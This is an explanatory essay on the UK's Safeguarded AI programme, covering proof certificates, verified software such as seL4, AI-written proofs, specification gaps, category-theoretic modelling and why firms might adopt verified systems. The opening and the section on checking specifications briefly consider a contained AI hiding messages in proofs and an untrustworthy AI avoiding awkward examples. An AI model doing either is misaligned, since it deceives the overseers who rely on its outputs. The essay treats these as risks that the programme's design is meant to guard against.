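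Any theorem has many proofs, so the proof could also carry a hidden message and would have to stay in the container with the checker. A unique answer can still be harmful if the question is badly specified. If the engineers forget to exclude a toxic fibre that is slightly lighter than the safe ones, the mask that best meets the specification may well be toxic. Dalrymple himself calls the approach quite restrictive and estimates that it suits only a modest share of the economy. The verified software that the programme now works on doesn't meet the standard of a unique answer, because countless different programs can satisfy the same specification.

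### A certificate in numbers

Now suppose that the specification is right as well, and all that remains is the proof. A toy grid shows what a certificate does. Let x be the frequency's deviation from 50 hertz, in tenths of a hertz, and let y be the surplus of power, in some convenient unit. A surplus pushes the frequency up, and the controller responds to a high frequency by reducing generation. Suppose that each step works like this:

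new x = 0.6x + 0.6y

new y = 0.6y − 0.6x

If the grid starts with x = 0 and y = 4, the deviation rises to 2.4 after one step and 2.88 after two. The operator wants to know whether it can ever reach 5, the edge of the permitted band. A simulation can answer that for one starting point, but there are infinitely many. So take V = x² + y². After one step, V becomes

(0.6x + 0.6y)² + (0.6y − 0.6x)² = 0.72(x² + y²).

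V therefore falls by 28% at every step, wherever the grid starts. In the example it goes from 16 to 11.52 to 8.29, even while the deviation is growing. Mathematicians call a function that keeps falling like this a Lyapunov function. If V starts at 16 or less, it never exceeds 16, so the circle V = 16 acts as a barrier that the grid can't cross from inside. This keeps x between −4 and 4, and the frequency between 49.6 and 50.4 hertz.

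The barrier also holds against shocks. x and y can be drawn as a point on a map, at a distance of √V from the centre. Each step shrinks that distance to about 85% of what it was. A point at most 4 from the centre ends up at most 3.4 from it, so a shock that moves it by no more than 0.6 can't push it past 4. The guarantee holds even if an enemy chooses every such shock, so the operator doesn't need to know how likely they are.

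This certificate took one line of algebra to check, but finding it takes some searching because other natural choices fail. From the same starting point, x² rises from 0 to 5.76 in the first step, and |x| + |y| rises from 4 to 4.8. For a system this simple, a standard calculation will produce a suitable V, but engineers have no such method for a large grid with neural controllers.

Checking also becomes harder when V is a neural network, as Ammann proposes for such grids. The inequality has to hold at every point of a continuous region, and testing a million points doesn't prove that it does. If a checker cuts the region into boxes, the number of boxes grows rapidly with the number of variables, as it does with interval arithmetic.

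The software counterpart of a barrier is called an invariant. For example, suppose a loop adds up the numbers from 1 to n. The invariant "after i rounds, the total is i(i + 1)/2" is true before the loop starts, and each round keeps it true, so it is true at the end for every n. Finding invariants is a large part of the work of proving a program correct.

### What large proofs used to cost

The classic case is seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that has full control of the hardware. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) reported a proof that the kernel's C code does exactly what an abstract specification describes. The kernel has 8,700 lines of C, and the proof took 200,000 lines, about 23 for each line of code. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, says the proof covers 7,500 of the 8,700 lines.

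The team spent a little over two person-years designing and writing the kernel, and about 20 proving it correct. The proof itself took 11 of those 20, and the other nine went into tools and methods that others could reuse. The team expected a similar kernel to need only six. Later work extended the proof to the binary code and to access control, as Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*. By 2017 the proof had grown to about 480,000 lines.

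Changing the kernel could also take a lot of work. A new system call that combined existing ones took a day to write and less than a week to prove. Adding a new kind of single-use permission changed less than 5% of the code, but repairing the proof took about a person-year because the feature broke invariants that other parts of the kernel relied on. A larger system has more of these connections, so the work of proving it can grow much faster than the code.

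The money spent on the proof did help the team find defects. Student projects and a port to another processor had already turned up 16 in the C code, and the proof found another 144. Many of those 144 were simple slips, and some could have crashed the kernel or let an attacker in.

The best evidence that such proofs help against real attackers comes from HACMS, a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In *The HACMS program*, Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017) report that professional hackers given six weeks with the source code and documents of several vehicles found serious weaknesses in all of them. They could take over a quadcopter in mid-flight and crash its operator's computer. Researchers then rebuilt the quadcopter with about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code, and the hackers failed to break in when given another six weeks.

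In the next, harder test, the researchers put seL4 on the quadcopter and on a Boeing helicopter large enough to carry two people, and gave the hackers full administrator rights over one compartment of the software. The hackers wrecked the camera application in that compartment, in the quadcopter's case during flight, but they couldn't break out of the compartment or disturb the flight. Most of the software in the compartment was unverified, but verifying the parts that isolated it from the controls was enough, which makes the cost of seL4 easier to justify.

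These results are impressive but narrow. The rules excluded physical attacks, and the researchers assumed that the hardware worked. They proved, for example, that the quadcopter ignores any message without valid credentials, a property as easy to state as a frequency band. Nobody proved that the helicopter wouldn't hit anything. The hackers' failure is a test result from a limited period, though six weeks with the source code is a tough test.

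### Proofs written by AI

The old objection about cost depends on how much work people have to do, and language models now do some of it. *DafnyBench* (Loughridge, Ahrenbach and colleagues, 2024) tested models on more than 750 programs in Dafny, a language whose verifier tries to prove each program correct. The verifier handles routine steps but needs hints, such as loop invariants, for others. The best model supplied enough hints for 68% of the programs. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) reports a figure of 96% about a year later.

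They also set a harder task, which they call vericoding. The language model gets a formal specification and has to write both the program and the proof. Their benchmark has 3,029 specifications in Dafny, 2,334 in Rust (with a verifier called Verus) and 7,141 in Lean, a proof assistant that mathematicians also use. Off-the-shelf models succeeded 82% of the time in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. Lean leaves less to an automatic solver than Dafny, but the problems also differ, so the gap can't be attributed to the languages alone. The results date from September 2025, and newer models would probably do better.

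The physicist Max Tegmark co-authored both benchmarks and is a leading advocate of provably safe AI. In *Provably Safe AI* (2025), he presents the same figures as a sign of rapid progress and says that his team is using the method on the messaging app Signal. He has a stake in the result, but his team has published the benchmark, so others can run it.

A success rate of 96% is very good for a proof search, though it would be terrible for a safety system. The checker catches the other 4%, and people or a better model can try those again. The more serious doubt is whether proof search will work on much larger programs. The programs in *DafnyBench* average about 70 lines, and seL4 is more than 100 times as long. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) reports some results for programs between these sizes. Lahiri, a researcher at Microsoft, helped to build VeriStruct, which verified nearly all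 the functions in 11 modules for storing data, such as linked lists and hash maps. But he acknowledges that most work so far concerns self-contained problems, while real software has many parts that run at once and depend on one another.

Two papers from 2026 move closer to industrial practice by testing language models on seL4's own theorems. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang et al., 2026) presents a system called AutoReal. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) describes a search in which a specially trained language model proposes each step of a proof and fixed rules repair its mistakes. This work is realistic, but it is easier than the original proof because people have already stated the theorems and built a large library of supporting facts. The models don't have to discover which invariants the kernel needs, whereas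 establishing invariants took 80% of the effort in the first and larger stage of the original proof.

The objection about cost has therefore lost most of its force for small programs that already have a specification. It has also weakened for systems like seL4, where the biggest savings may come in maintenance, because an AI could repair a proof each time someone changes the code. Even the critics have few objections to this use of AI. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says he is broadly in favour of using AI to build formally verified tools and software.

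### Who checks the specification

In the vericoding test, the researchers gave language models ready-made specifications and measured whether each program met its specification. This doesn't establish that the specifications matched what anyone wanted. *VERINA* (2025), a set of 189 programming problems in Lean, tests specification-writing as a separate skill. Lahiri thinks writing specifications is now the main bottleneck.

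Lahiri gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. One person might expect 1, 2, 3, 4. Another might want every repeated number gone, which leaves 1, 3, 4. An AI can write a flawless program for either reading and prove that it is correct. Lahiri uses the term "intent formalization" for turning what a person wants into something that a machine can check. This could be a few examples, a condition on every output, or a complete description from which software generates the code. He stresses that only the user can decide whether the result is right.

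Expert review doesn't reliably catch incomplete specifications. Lahiri cites one that GPT-4 wrote for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required that everything in the result appear in both lists and that nothing appear twice, and expert reviewers had labelled it "strong". But an empty result breaks neither rule, so a program that always returns nothing could be proved to meet the specification. In the same way, a grid controller could stay within a frequency limit while cutting off power to Leeds.

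An automatic check had found the gap. It alters a correct output and tests whether the specification rejects the result. For the lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], the correct output is [2, 3]. If the altered outputs are [], [2], [2, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], the faulty specification rejects only the last two and scores 50%. A corrected specification, which also requires every shared element to appear in the output, rejects all four. Across the whole set of specifications, the method found three that experts had mislabelled and two that copying errors had made inconsistent.

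Someone still has to supply the correct outputs, and the alterations have to resemble mistakes that people and AI make. Another of Lahiri's projects, TiCoder, gets the correct outputs by asking the user. It has an AI write several candidate programs, looks for an input on which their outputs differ, and asks which output is right. In one study, 15 professional developers judged AI-written code correctly 84% of the time with TiCoder and 40% without it. The study was small and used benchmark problems, but the result makes sense because people often find it easier to judge a concrete case than a formula.

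A grid operator could work in much the same way. The software might show two imaginary evenings, one in which the controller lets a transformer run hot for an hour and one in which it disconnects 5,000 homes, and the operator would say which is acceptable. Ammann wants tools like this to bring out edge cases and hidden assumptions for people to judge. The tools can only cover possibilities that a person or an AI has thought of, and an untrustworthy AI could avoid picking awkward examples. Ammann accepts that how much AI can help the programme depends on how reliable and well aligned the AI turns out to be.

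She agrees with the critics on the underlying point. Her thesis says that as proofs get easier, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which is close to Labenz's worry about world models. Experience with verified software supports this. When researchers tested C compilers with random programs, they found 325 bugs, a few of them in CompCert, a compiler with a proof of correctness. CompCert's bugs were in a part that the proof didn't cover and in its model of the hardware. The researchers spent six years of processor time looking for errors in the verified part and found none.

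Klein and colleagues, the seL4 team, had already heard a cynical version of this objection, that a proof only shows that the code has exactly the same bugs as its specification. They granted the point but replied that their specification was a third of the size of the C code and much simpler to think about. The specification took about four person-months to write, compared with 20 person-years for the proof. If an AI had done all the proving, most of the remaining work would have been those four person-months, plus the time others would need to read the specification and decide whether they believe it.

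## Whether category theory is the right foundation

The function V that certified the toy grid covers one small system described in one mathematical language, but engineers describe a real grid in several. For generators they write differential equations, which give how quickly speeds and voltages change. For the weather they might use a Markov process, in which the chances of each next state depend only on the present one. For repair crews and spare parts they can use a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens sit in places and each event removes some tokens and adds others. A neural controller is a formula with a great many fitted numbers.

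Each language has its own tools and kinds of proof, but a single blackout can involve events described in all of them. For example, a storm brings down a line, the generators speed up, the controller misjudges the readings, and the depot has no spare transformer.

Translating directly between every pair of nine languages would take 36 translations, while a common language would need only nine. Ammann also argues in her 2026 thesis that building the programme's tools around any one existing language would limit in advance what people could use them for. She wants a common language in which experts can express, combine and refine the others. It has to handle both continuous and discrete states; behaviour that is fixed, random or unknown; and both ordinary probabilities and Knightian uncertainty. Neural controllers are more of a practical problem than a conceptual one. A neural network is a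 continuous function, but software can work with it efficiently only if the language keeps the layout of its numbers visible.

### Boxes, interfaces and wires

Ammann is betting that category theory can supply this language. A category consists of objects and arrows between them. If one arrow ends where another begins, the two combine into a single arrow, and in a longer chain it doesn't matter which pair is combined first. In *Can the Most Abstract Math Make the World a Better Place?*, a March 2026 column for Quanta Magazine, the science writer Natalie Wolchover uses the example of chess, where the objects are legal positions and the arrows are moves. Tom Leinster, a mathematician at the University of Edinburgh, told her that the black king could be a saltshaker, because what makes it a king is how it moves and captures. By ignoring what things are made of, mathematicians can treat circuits,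 Petri nets and the structure of a computer program as diagrams of the same general kind.

The programme relies on a version called the double operadic theory of systems, or DOTS. In *Towards a double operadic theory of systems*, Libkind and Myers (2025) list the questions that anyone using a particular kind of model has to answer: what counts as a system, what its interface is, how interfaces can connect, what system results, and when one system simplifies or simulates another. If the answers fit together in the right way, the general theorems apply. Libkind and Myers leave "system" undefined because the word means different things in different fields and, in their view, people needn't agree on one meaning.

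A grid controller, for example, is a box that takes in a frequency reading and sends an order to a power station. The reading and the order make up its interface, and the rest of the grid interacts with the controller only through them. A wiring diagram shows which outputs go to which inputs. In DOTS the wiring is itself a mathematical object, so people can prove things about it before they know what is in the boxes. Filling in the boxes produces a larger box with its own interface, which people can wire into a still larger system.

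Some connections have no direction. For example, two electrical components that meet at a terminal have the same voltage there, and neither sends it to the other. In a discussion on the Category Theory Zulip (2026), a chat server for mathematicians, Evan Patterson described systems that share variables in this way as one of the two most important classes of example in DOTS, along with machines that have inputs and outputs.

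The "double" in the name refers to a second kind of arrow, from one system to another. Such an arrow might map a power-station model with a thousand variables to a simple one with two. Earlier categorical theories left these arrows out, allowed them only between systems with identical interfaces, or required dividing every interface into inputs and outputs. Libkind and Myers wanted to avoid these limits because many things engineers study are such arrows, including a system's possible histories and its Lyapunov functions.

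The programme needs category theory to supply compositionality theorems, which derive a fact about the whole from facts about the parts and their wiring. Libkind and Myers acknowledge that the parts don't always determine everything about the whole in a usable way. For instance, two parts that are each stable on their own can be unstable when wired in a loop.

### A loop of two boxes

Control theorists have had a test for such loops since the 1960s. Suppose one box is the grid, where a surplus of power pushes the frequency up, and the other is a controller, which responds to the frequency by changing the power. Let F be the largest deviation in frequency over some period and P the largest deviation in power, in convenient units. Engineers study each box separately and find that

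F ≤ 0.5P + a

P ≤ 1.5F + b

where a and b allow for the starting conditions and outside shocks. The numbers 0.5 and 1.5 are the gains of the two boxes. Putting the second line into the first gives F ≤ 0.75F + a + 0.5b, and therefore

F ≤ 4a + 2b.

Small shocks therefore cause only small deviations, even though the controller amplifies its input, and showing this doesn't require studying the two boxes together. The same argument works whenever the gains multiply to less than 1, which is the small-gain condition.

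With gains of 0.9 and 1.2 the product is 1.08. The argument then gives F ≤ 1.08F plus something, which is true however large F is, so the engineers have no certificate. But the loop may still be stable. Write f and p for the deviations at a given moment, and suppose that

rate of change of f = −f + 0.9p

rate of change of p = −p − 1.2f.

These boxes have gains of 0.9 and 1.2, and the last minus sign means that the controller cuts power when the frequency is high. Take V = 1.2f² + 0.9p². Its rate of change is

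2.4f(−f + 0.9p) + 1.8p(−p − 1.2f) = −2.4f² − 1.8p² = −2V.

V always falls, so the deviations die away. If somebody connects the controller backwards, it adds power when the frequency is high, and the last term becomes +1.2f. The gains stay the same, but the loop becomes unstable. If p starts at about 1.15 times f, both deviations grow by about 4% per unit of time.

A test that uses only the two gains can't distinguish the good controller from the backwards one, so it can't certify either. Engineers could add the sign of the response to the interface, and control theory has tests that use such information. They could then certify more loops, but they would have to prove and check more facts about each box. A general theory of wiring doesn't determine which facts are worth including in the interface, so engineers would still have to decide.

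### What Capucci and Myers prove

Capucci and Myers (2026), both funded by ARIA, show how to join certificates along the wiring in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*. They begin with a machine that has a set of states, a rule for moving to the next state when an input arrives, and a rule for producing an output. To certify it, someone chooses which states are safe, what to assume about the inputs and what to guarantee about the outputs. The certificate is valid if every input that meets the assumption takes a safe state to a safe state, and every safe state produces an output that meets the guarantee.

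These two conditions have almost the same form as the machine's two rules. Capucci and Myers therefore treat a certified machine as another machine, in a category where every set has some of its members marked as acceptable. They certify wiring in the same way, by requiring that the boxes' guarantees, together with assumptions about the outside world, imply everything that each box assumes. They show that certified boxes joined by certified wiring make a certified whole. Another rule carries a certificate from a simple model to a detailed one if an arrow of the right kind connects them.

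For differential equations, Capucci and Myers replace the yes-or-no conditions with Lyapunov functions that allow for inputs. Each box's function tends to fall by itself, but signals arriving through the wires can push it up. They call the allowance for this push "slack". When systems are joined, their slacks add up, and the combined function must still fall despite the total.

In the two-box loop with gains of 0.5 and 1.5, for example, V can be 1.5f² + 0.5p². Each box alone makes its part of V fall at a rate at least equal to that part's size, and the wires raise V at a rate of at most 0.75V, so V falls at a rate of at least 0.25V. For gains of 0.9 and 1.2, the best weights are the 1.2 and 0.9 used earlier, and the wires can raise V at a rate of up to 1.08V, which is more than the boxes are guaranteed to offset. For this loop, the slack rule therefore reduces to the small-gain condition.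 It also rejects the well-behaved controller, even though the same V certifies that loop when the insides of both boxes are known.

Capucci and Myers's worked example is a chain, in which one system affects another but not the reverse. Chains are easier to handle than loops, because in a linear chain a large enough weight on the first system makes its push on the second as small as one likes. The control theorist Eduardo Sontag, who introduced this kind of stability, had already shown that such systems can be chained. Grids are full of loops, so an example with a loop would have been more informative.

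The algebra is new, and it covers simple machines, random processes and differential equations with much the same rules. This is a real but limited step towards a common language. The Lyapunov case didn't fit the general construction that Capucci and Myers use for other machines, so they had to build a separate one with a similar structure. They leave practical implementation to later work, along with the supermartingale certificates that could limit the probability of a blackout, although they expect the theory to extend to these certificates.

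### The comparison with databases

The theory group is meant to deliver exact definitions of the modelling languages, operations for combining models, a file format that supports version control, and a library of theorems about composition. Ammann compares the most ambitious version of this work to the 1970 relational model of databases and the SQL software later built on it.

Edgar Codd, a computer scientist at IBM, proposed that people keep data in tables and describe what they want, while software works out how to find it. Previously, programmers had needed to know how the records were stored and linked. Ammann hopes to do something similar for uncertain knowledge about systems, with AI agents as the heaviest users. In the database she has in mind, an agent might have to supply a proof before it could record a fact, so checking the data and checking the proof would be one operation. If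 two agents made conflicting changes to a model of the grid, the software would identify the rule that the changes broke in combination, whereas today's tools would only show which lines of text differ.

The comparison is encouraging in one way, because Codd's proposal was also abstract mathematics, and people needed working prototypes to see whether it was fast enough to be useful. But almost anyone can understand a table, while Libkind and Myers's formal definition of a collection of systems is "a symmetric monoidal loose right module". Few grid engineers will want to learn what that means. They may not have to, just as people who use databases seldom know the algebra behind them. The programme would have to build good software that engineers can use without knowing the mathematics, and its theorems don't show that it can.

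### The mathematicians who kept their distance

Baez knows this mathematics as well as anyone outside the programme. In *Category Theorists in AI*, Baez (2025) wrote that he avoided AI because he disliked fashionable topics and thought people mainly used it to make the rich and powerful more so. He was glad the UK was funding safeguarded AI and thought good mathematicians would improve its chances, but he was pessimistic about AI safety in general because companies were racing to build AI.

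By August 2025 Baez was watching the programme with "profoundly mixed emotions". When a reader asked him to explain, he wrote that his methods for joining open systems, which his team uses to model epidemics, had helped to inspire DOTS. He wrote that someone who develops powerful applied mathematics can try to steer it towards good uses, avoid it if the possible harm is large, or stop worrying and let history decide. The last option seemed to him like wilfully avoiding responsibility, and he was wavering between the other two.

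His refusal to join is therefore not a verdict that category theory is the wrong tool.

Capucci replied that the category theorists were building a toolkit for modelling and verification. He said much of the work was combining things that already existed, and the innovation was mostly in doing all of it at once. He granted that people could misuse the results. He argued that category theorists work at such a general level that they can't rule out harmful applications, but that withdrawing from the world would waste the privilege and money society gives them. He thought they should encourage good uses and be politically active. This is a reasonable defence of taking part, but it accepts Baez's main point that a language that can describe any system can also describe a weapon, and that nothing in the mathematics would prevent this.

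Leinster's doubts were about ARIA itself, not about whether the theory works. In a comment on Baez's February post, he asked David Corfield, a philosopher funded by the programme, what the agency was like to work for. Leinster had received emails full of management-speak that never explained in plain English what ARIA was or did. He also suspected links to the military and intelligence world, because he had read somewhere that ARIA was meant to be a British counterpart to the US military's DARPA. Corfield answered that it had largely been great fun to exchange ideas with so many category theorists, that the goal was very ambitious, and that he had no reason to suspect anything troublesome. As a participant, he was well placed to notice interference in the daily work of the theory projects, but he might not know about the agency's wider connections.

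### Whether practitioners want it

Wolchover's column covers applied category theory as a whole, and she started out expecting little from it. She writes that "skepticism abounds", but she quotes no sceptics from outside the field. The doubts in her column come from two people the programme funds. Capucci told her it was a bit true that applied category theorists are underdogs nobody likes. Amar Hadzihasanovic, of Tallinn University of Technology, said that when they offer to rebuild somebody's model on better principles, the modeller asks how long it will take, and the answer is discouraging: "It's a big investment before you can reap the benefits."

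Climate science is an example of the problem. Baez once hoped that category theory would help there, since a climate model joins many separate models of air, ocean, ice and land. Modellers have joined them without much mathematical rigour, but the results work well enough that few want to start again. Baez and others told Wolchover that applied category theorists had made no headway in the field.

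Category theorists have done better in epidemiology. Modellers often draw an epidemic as a set of stocks (people who are susceptible, infected or recovered) with flows between them. Baez, the Topos Institute and the Canadian computer scientist Nate Osgood helped to develop StockFlow, software that turns these diagrams into equations and lets specialists combine models they have written separately. Osgood had wanted something like this during Canada's pandemic response, when experts from different fields couldn't combine what they knew using existing software. Leinster, though suspicious of ARIA, called StockFlow "serious stuff" that people could use. But it has not yet spread among epidemiologists, and Osgood is teaching it to his students, hoping the next generation will adopt it.

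Wolchover concluded that the approach was plausible and worth trying. This fairly summarizes her evidence, though much of it came from people who work in the field.

Applied category theorists have been harder on themselves in private discussions that they later made public. In an older thread on the Category Theory Zulip, Jules Hedges warned that many of his colleagues would be shocked when they met real problems. He said these nearly always have awkward complications that differ each time, so no general method handles them neatly. He thought that turning a finished theory into a working application was at least as hard as developing the theory and took almost entirely different skills. Hedges has since worked with Glaive, a Glasgow non-profit that ARIA supports. Others in the thread pointed out that restating a subject in categorical terms sometimes just makes it more complicated. An organiser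 of the field's conferences joked that the field might consist of "all the applications of category theory that haven't worked very well yet", because the successful ones, such as in computer science and quantum computing, have their own conferences.

AI could weaken Hadzihasanovic's objection about the time required. If agents can rebuild a model in an afternoon, nobody has to wait years for the benefits. But AI could also weaken the case for a new language, because agents might be able to translate between existing ones. Their training data contains far more ordinary modelling code than anything based on DOTS. Someone would still have to check that each translation preserved the meaning, though, and a common language with exact definitions could make that much easier.

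### The narrowing of November 2025

Baez's February post listed nine category-theory projects funded by the programme. They included work on diagrams for random processes, Petri nets for systems that switch between modes of operation, and imprecise probability, which gives upper and lower limits on the chance of unsafe behaviour. Other projects were developing programming languages, ways to measure how much two systems' behaviour differs, and logics for stating specifications.

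Myers was given the job of fitting these together, which Baez thought would be a huge task. In November 2025, when about 60 people from the programme met in Edinburgh, Baez reported that the programme had changed course. According to his Azimuth blog post *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (2025), Dalrymple had separated all but a few of the theory teams from the main project and left those teams free to work on whatever they liked. The remaining work had three parts. Hadzihasanovic, Owen Lynch and others would build a "categorical core", software that lets people program with the concepts of category theory. Myers would continue with DOTS. Other teams would develop example applications, including one by Jade Master on coloured Petri nets, in which the tokens carry data.

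Baez was reporting what participants had told him, and he apologised for any errors. Teams that left the main project didn't necessarily lose their grants. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page has since listed as active the projects of Corfield, Myers and Filippo Bonchi, who works on measuring differences in behaviour. It has listed some others as closed. Corfield (2025) had already placed DOTS at the centre of the approach nine months before the change, in *Category-theoretic systems theory*, the slides for a talk.

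Dalrymple's decision looks sensible. The programme had funded many formalisms to find a way of combining formalisms, and then had to combine those too. One theory that people can test by the end of 2027 is worth more to the programme than nine that don't fit together. The decision also shows that integration was harder than the programme originally assumed, which matters because Capucci had described integration as the innovative part. It also makes the programme more dependent on DOTS. Ammann's thesis of May 2026 still calls for handling random behaviour and Knightian uncertainty, so the smaller group has to develop ways to do this itself or borrow them from teams that no longer report to it.

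### What exists so far

Myers, Libkind, Capucci, Jason Brown and others were supposed to write a text of about 300 pages on how the whole system works by September 2026. Libkind and Myers lead the theory work together, according to Libkind's profile on the site of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The Cognitive Revolution's notes to Dalrymple's 2026 interview mention a thesis of hundreds of pages among the theory that the programme funded. In early October 2026, only days after the deadline, no public copy of the text was easy to find. It is too early to call the text late, but mathematicians outside the programme have had little chance to judge it.

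Work on the theory has continued. *Hyperdoctrines in DOTS* (Nachmany, 2026), an August talk for the Topos Institute seminar, still refers to Libkind and Myers's 2025 paper for the theory. Nachmany aimed for a "40% technical-level", which meant listeners should already know what a double category is, along with several special kinds of functor (a map from one category to another). This is normal for a research seminar, but it gives an idea of how hard the theory would be to understand for the people who would have to trust a grid model written in it.

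The software is meant to close that gap. Topos is building CatColab, a shared online environment for formal modelling, and demonstrated how to build models in it at the programme's Bristol meeting in August 2025. Its makers call this "conceptual modeling", which means setting out a system's parts and how they are related. That is a useful start, and a grid engineer could probably learn it without any category theory. But to certify a controller, people would also need to write specifications, attach certificates and check them across the wiring, and a demonstration of model-building gives no evidence that CatColab can do any of that.

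A programme notebook, which includes Ink & Switch's *SDCPNs*, shows what the example applications look like. It starts with an ordinary Petri net and adds one feature at a time until the net can represent data that changes over time and random events. The result can describe an industrial gas supply chain, a fleet of trucks and a semiconductor factory. The notebook also introduces alifib, an experimental programming language and proof assistant in which diagrams are the programs. The Petri net examples show that one formalism can describe quite different businesses, but not yet that category theory was necessary, because engineers could use such a net without it.

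### A fair comparison with ordinary tools

Engineers already build large models out of parts. In Simulink they connect boxes with directed signals, and in Modelica they join components through shared variables, so ordinary tools cover both of Patterson's main classes. Ordinary tools also provide some of the smaller benefits that category theorists advertise. Baez told Wolchover that if a modeller types 35 into conventional software, the program doesn't record whether it means dollars, people or doses of a drug. This does cause mistakes, but Modelica lets people attach units to numbers. The programme has to offer something these tools lack, and the obvious candidate is a proof about the whole that follows from proofs about the parts.

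A participant in the Zulip thread suggested a good test of whether a categorical account has made anything clearer: can people now easily do something that used to be difficult? For the programme, the test could be an experiment in which two teams of engineers, none of them category theorists, model the same stretch of grid and certify its controller. One team would use its normal tools and existing verifiers, and the other would use the programme's toolkit. Both would get the same AI help, and the hours the second team spent learning the toolkit would count toward its total.

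The first team would probably finish first. The organisers would then replace a battery with a different type, swap a fixed demand forecast for a random one, and install a neural controller in one substation. If the toolkit works as intended, the second team should have to prove only the new part and check its connections, while the first team may have to redo much of its proof. The savings could be large, since adding one feature to seL4, the verified operating-system kernel, took about a person-year of proof repair. The organisers could also plant mistakes where models join, such as a wrong unit or a missing connection, and count how many each team finds.

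They would also need to count the safe designs that each method rejects. If a toolkit produced proofs quickly but rejected every loop with a gain product above 1, the operator would have to accept a slower controller, and might reasonably prefer to wait longer for a proof of a more responsive one. Epidemiologists could run a simpler version of this test with StockFlow now, by giving two groups the same outbreak to model and asking each to add a new vaccine halfway through.

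## Whether verified systems can compete and would be adopted

Even if the programme's toolkit won such a contest and engineers could certify a grid controller in a week, someone would still have to buy the controller. In his original thesis, Dalrymple accepted that a system's safety matters only if people are willing to use the system in place of something less safe. Critics doubt that they will, because a verified system usually does less than unverified AI or costs more, and a firm with competitors has little reason to accept that unless someone forces it to.

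### What verified systems can't do

Hatfield-Dodds welcomes verified software, but in *Formal Verification is Overrated* he considers a plan to build verified tools instead of general AI "uncompetitive", because he doubts that explicitly written programs will beat machine learning at what it does best. Programmers spent decades writing rules for translation, for instance, but neural networks that learned from examples now do it far better. People would keep using general AI for such work, and someone would still have to deal with its risks.

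The programme always planned to use neural networks. But Hatfield-Dodds points out that even a very small model by current standards, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verification tools to handle usefully. Dalrymple would get round this by having a large model design small networks, each with a single job, and verifying those. A small network may be excellent at deciding when to charge a battery, but it can't read a customer's complaint, work out that the meter is faulty and write a polite reply.

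In a January 2025 podcast interview for the Future of Life Institute, *David Dalrymple on Safeguarded, Transformative AI*, Dalrymple said the method would not produce "drop-in remote workers". He said that only a minority of valuable work could be defined, or would be worth defining, in enough detail.

The host, Gus Docker, asked what burden working this way would place on a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Dalrymple thought the largest would be changing its business model, because it could no longer serve one product to everybody over the web. It would need new interfaces, several layers of verification software and new institutions around the product. He expected the initial training of the AI to stay much the same, and the later training, which shapes how a model uses what it knows, to become more cost-effective. The AI might also become more capable, because feedback from a proof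 checker is limited only by the company's computing power, whereas people who grade essays or bridge designs are slow and expensive. This was a guess about a method that nobody had tried on that scale. Dalrymple also warned that a company could use the same training to get the capabilities without the safety.

Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that AI can be limited to giving advice. A user can write a loop that keeps asking it for the best next action, as commands for a robot, which turns the tool into an agent. This is a good objection to plans that rely on keeping AI passive, but Dalrymple wanted autonomous agents, each limited to one domain. An agent that runs the production of monoclonal antibodies (a type of drug made by living cells) would do nothing else, and a grid controller run in a loop would still only control the grid. The objection does apply to the general AI inside the container,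 because its owner could always ask it for something outside the specification and might make a lot of money by doing so.

Dalrymple has roughly estimated how much of the economy the method could reach. In January 2025 he spoke of special-purpose AI, for tasks that people can define formally, as covering 15% of it. In 2026 he told The Cognitive Revolution that tasks with unique answers, the only kind he would give to a contained superintelligence, generate about 5 to 12% of GDP. Requiring a unique answer is stricter than requiring a formal definition, so the lower figure doesn't necessarily mean he had become more pessimistic. Both figures are personal estimates, given without a supporting list of industries, and are best read as orders of magnitude.

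In an economy of £3 trillion a year, roughly the size of Britain's, tasks that make up 5 to 12% of GDP are worth £150 billion to £360 billion. AI would add only part of that value. If it made those tasks a fifth more productive, the economy would grow by 1 to 2.4%, and many people expect far more from unrestricted AI. But GDP understates the importance of some of these tasks. Electricity, for example, accounts for a small share of national income, but hardly anything works without it. Dalrymple finds it "spookily fortunate" that so many well-defined problems are in critical infrastructure. His estimate nonetheless puts about nine-tenths of the economy out of reach, so he and Hatfield-Dodds largely agree on this point.

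### What a firm would choose

Suppose that a firm can run its business with either of two AI systems. (The figures are invented.) The unverified one earns £100 million a year but has a 1% chance each year of a failure that would cost the firm £500 million and society £5 billion in all, including the firm's share. The verified one earns £80 million and almost never fails. On average, the unverified system is worth

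to the firm: 100 − 0.01 × 500 = £95 million a year

to society: 100 − 0.01 × 5,000 = £50 million a year.

The verified system is worth £80 million to both the firm and society. The firm chooses the unverified system because it is worth more to the firm, and society is £30 million a year worse off.

The firm would choose the verified system only if the chance of failure were above 4%, since the £20 million it gives up by doing so is 4% of £500 million. For society, the break-even point is 0.4%, so at any risk between 0.4% and 4% the firm would reject the verified system even though society would be better off with it.

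Experience won't correct this quickly. With a 1% chance of failure each year, the firm has about a 90% chance of getting through ten years without one, and by then its managers may well think the risk is smaller than they were told. Over that time, a competitor that chose the verified system would have earned £20 million less a year.

A government could make the firm pay for more of the damage, but the firm would prefer the verified system only if it had to bear over £2 billion of the loss. A firm with £1 billion in assets can't lose more than that, and a 1% chance of losing £1 billion costs it just £10 million a year on average. Compulsory insurance would work better, because the premium for the full £5 billion would be at least £50 million a year, provided that insurers could tell which systems carry a 1% risk. The government could also forbid the unverified system. However, a rule in one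 country would send some of the business abroad, and damage from a very powerful AI might cross the border. Adoption on the scale Dalrymple originally wanted therefore depended on an international agreement.

Cheaper proofs would help even without government intervention. If AI made proofs cheap enough for the verified system to earn more than £95 million, the firm would choose it out of self-interest.

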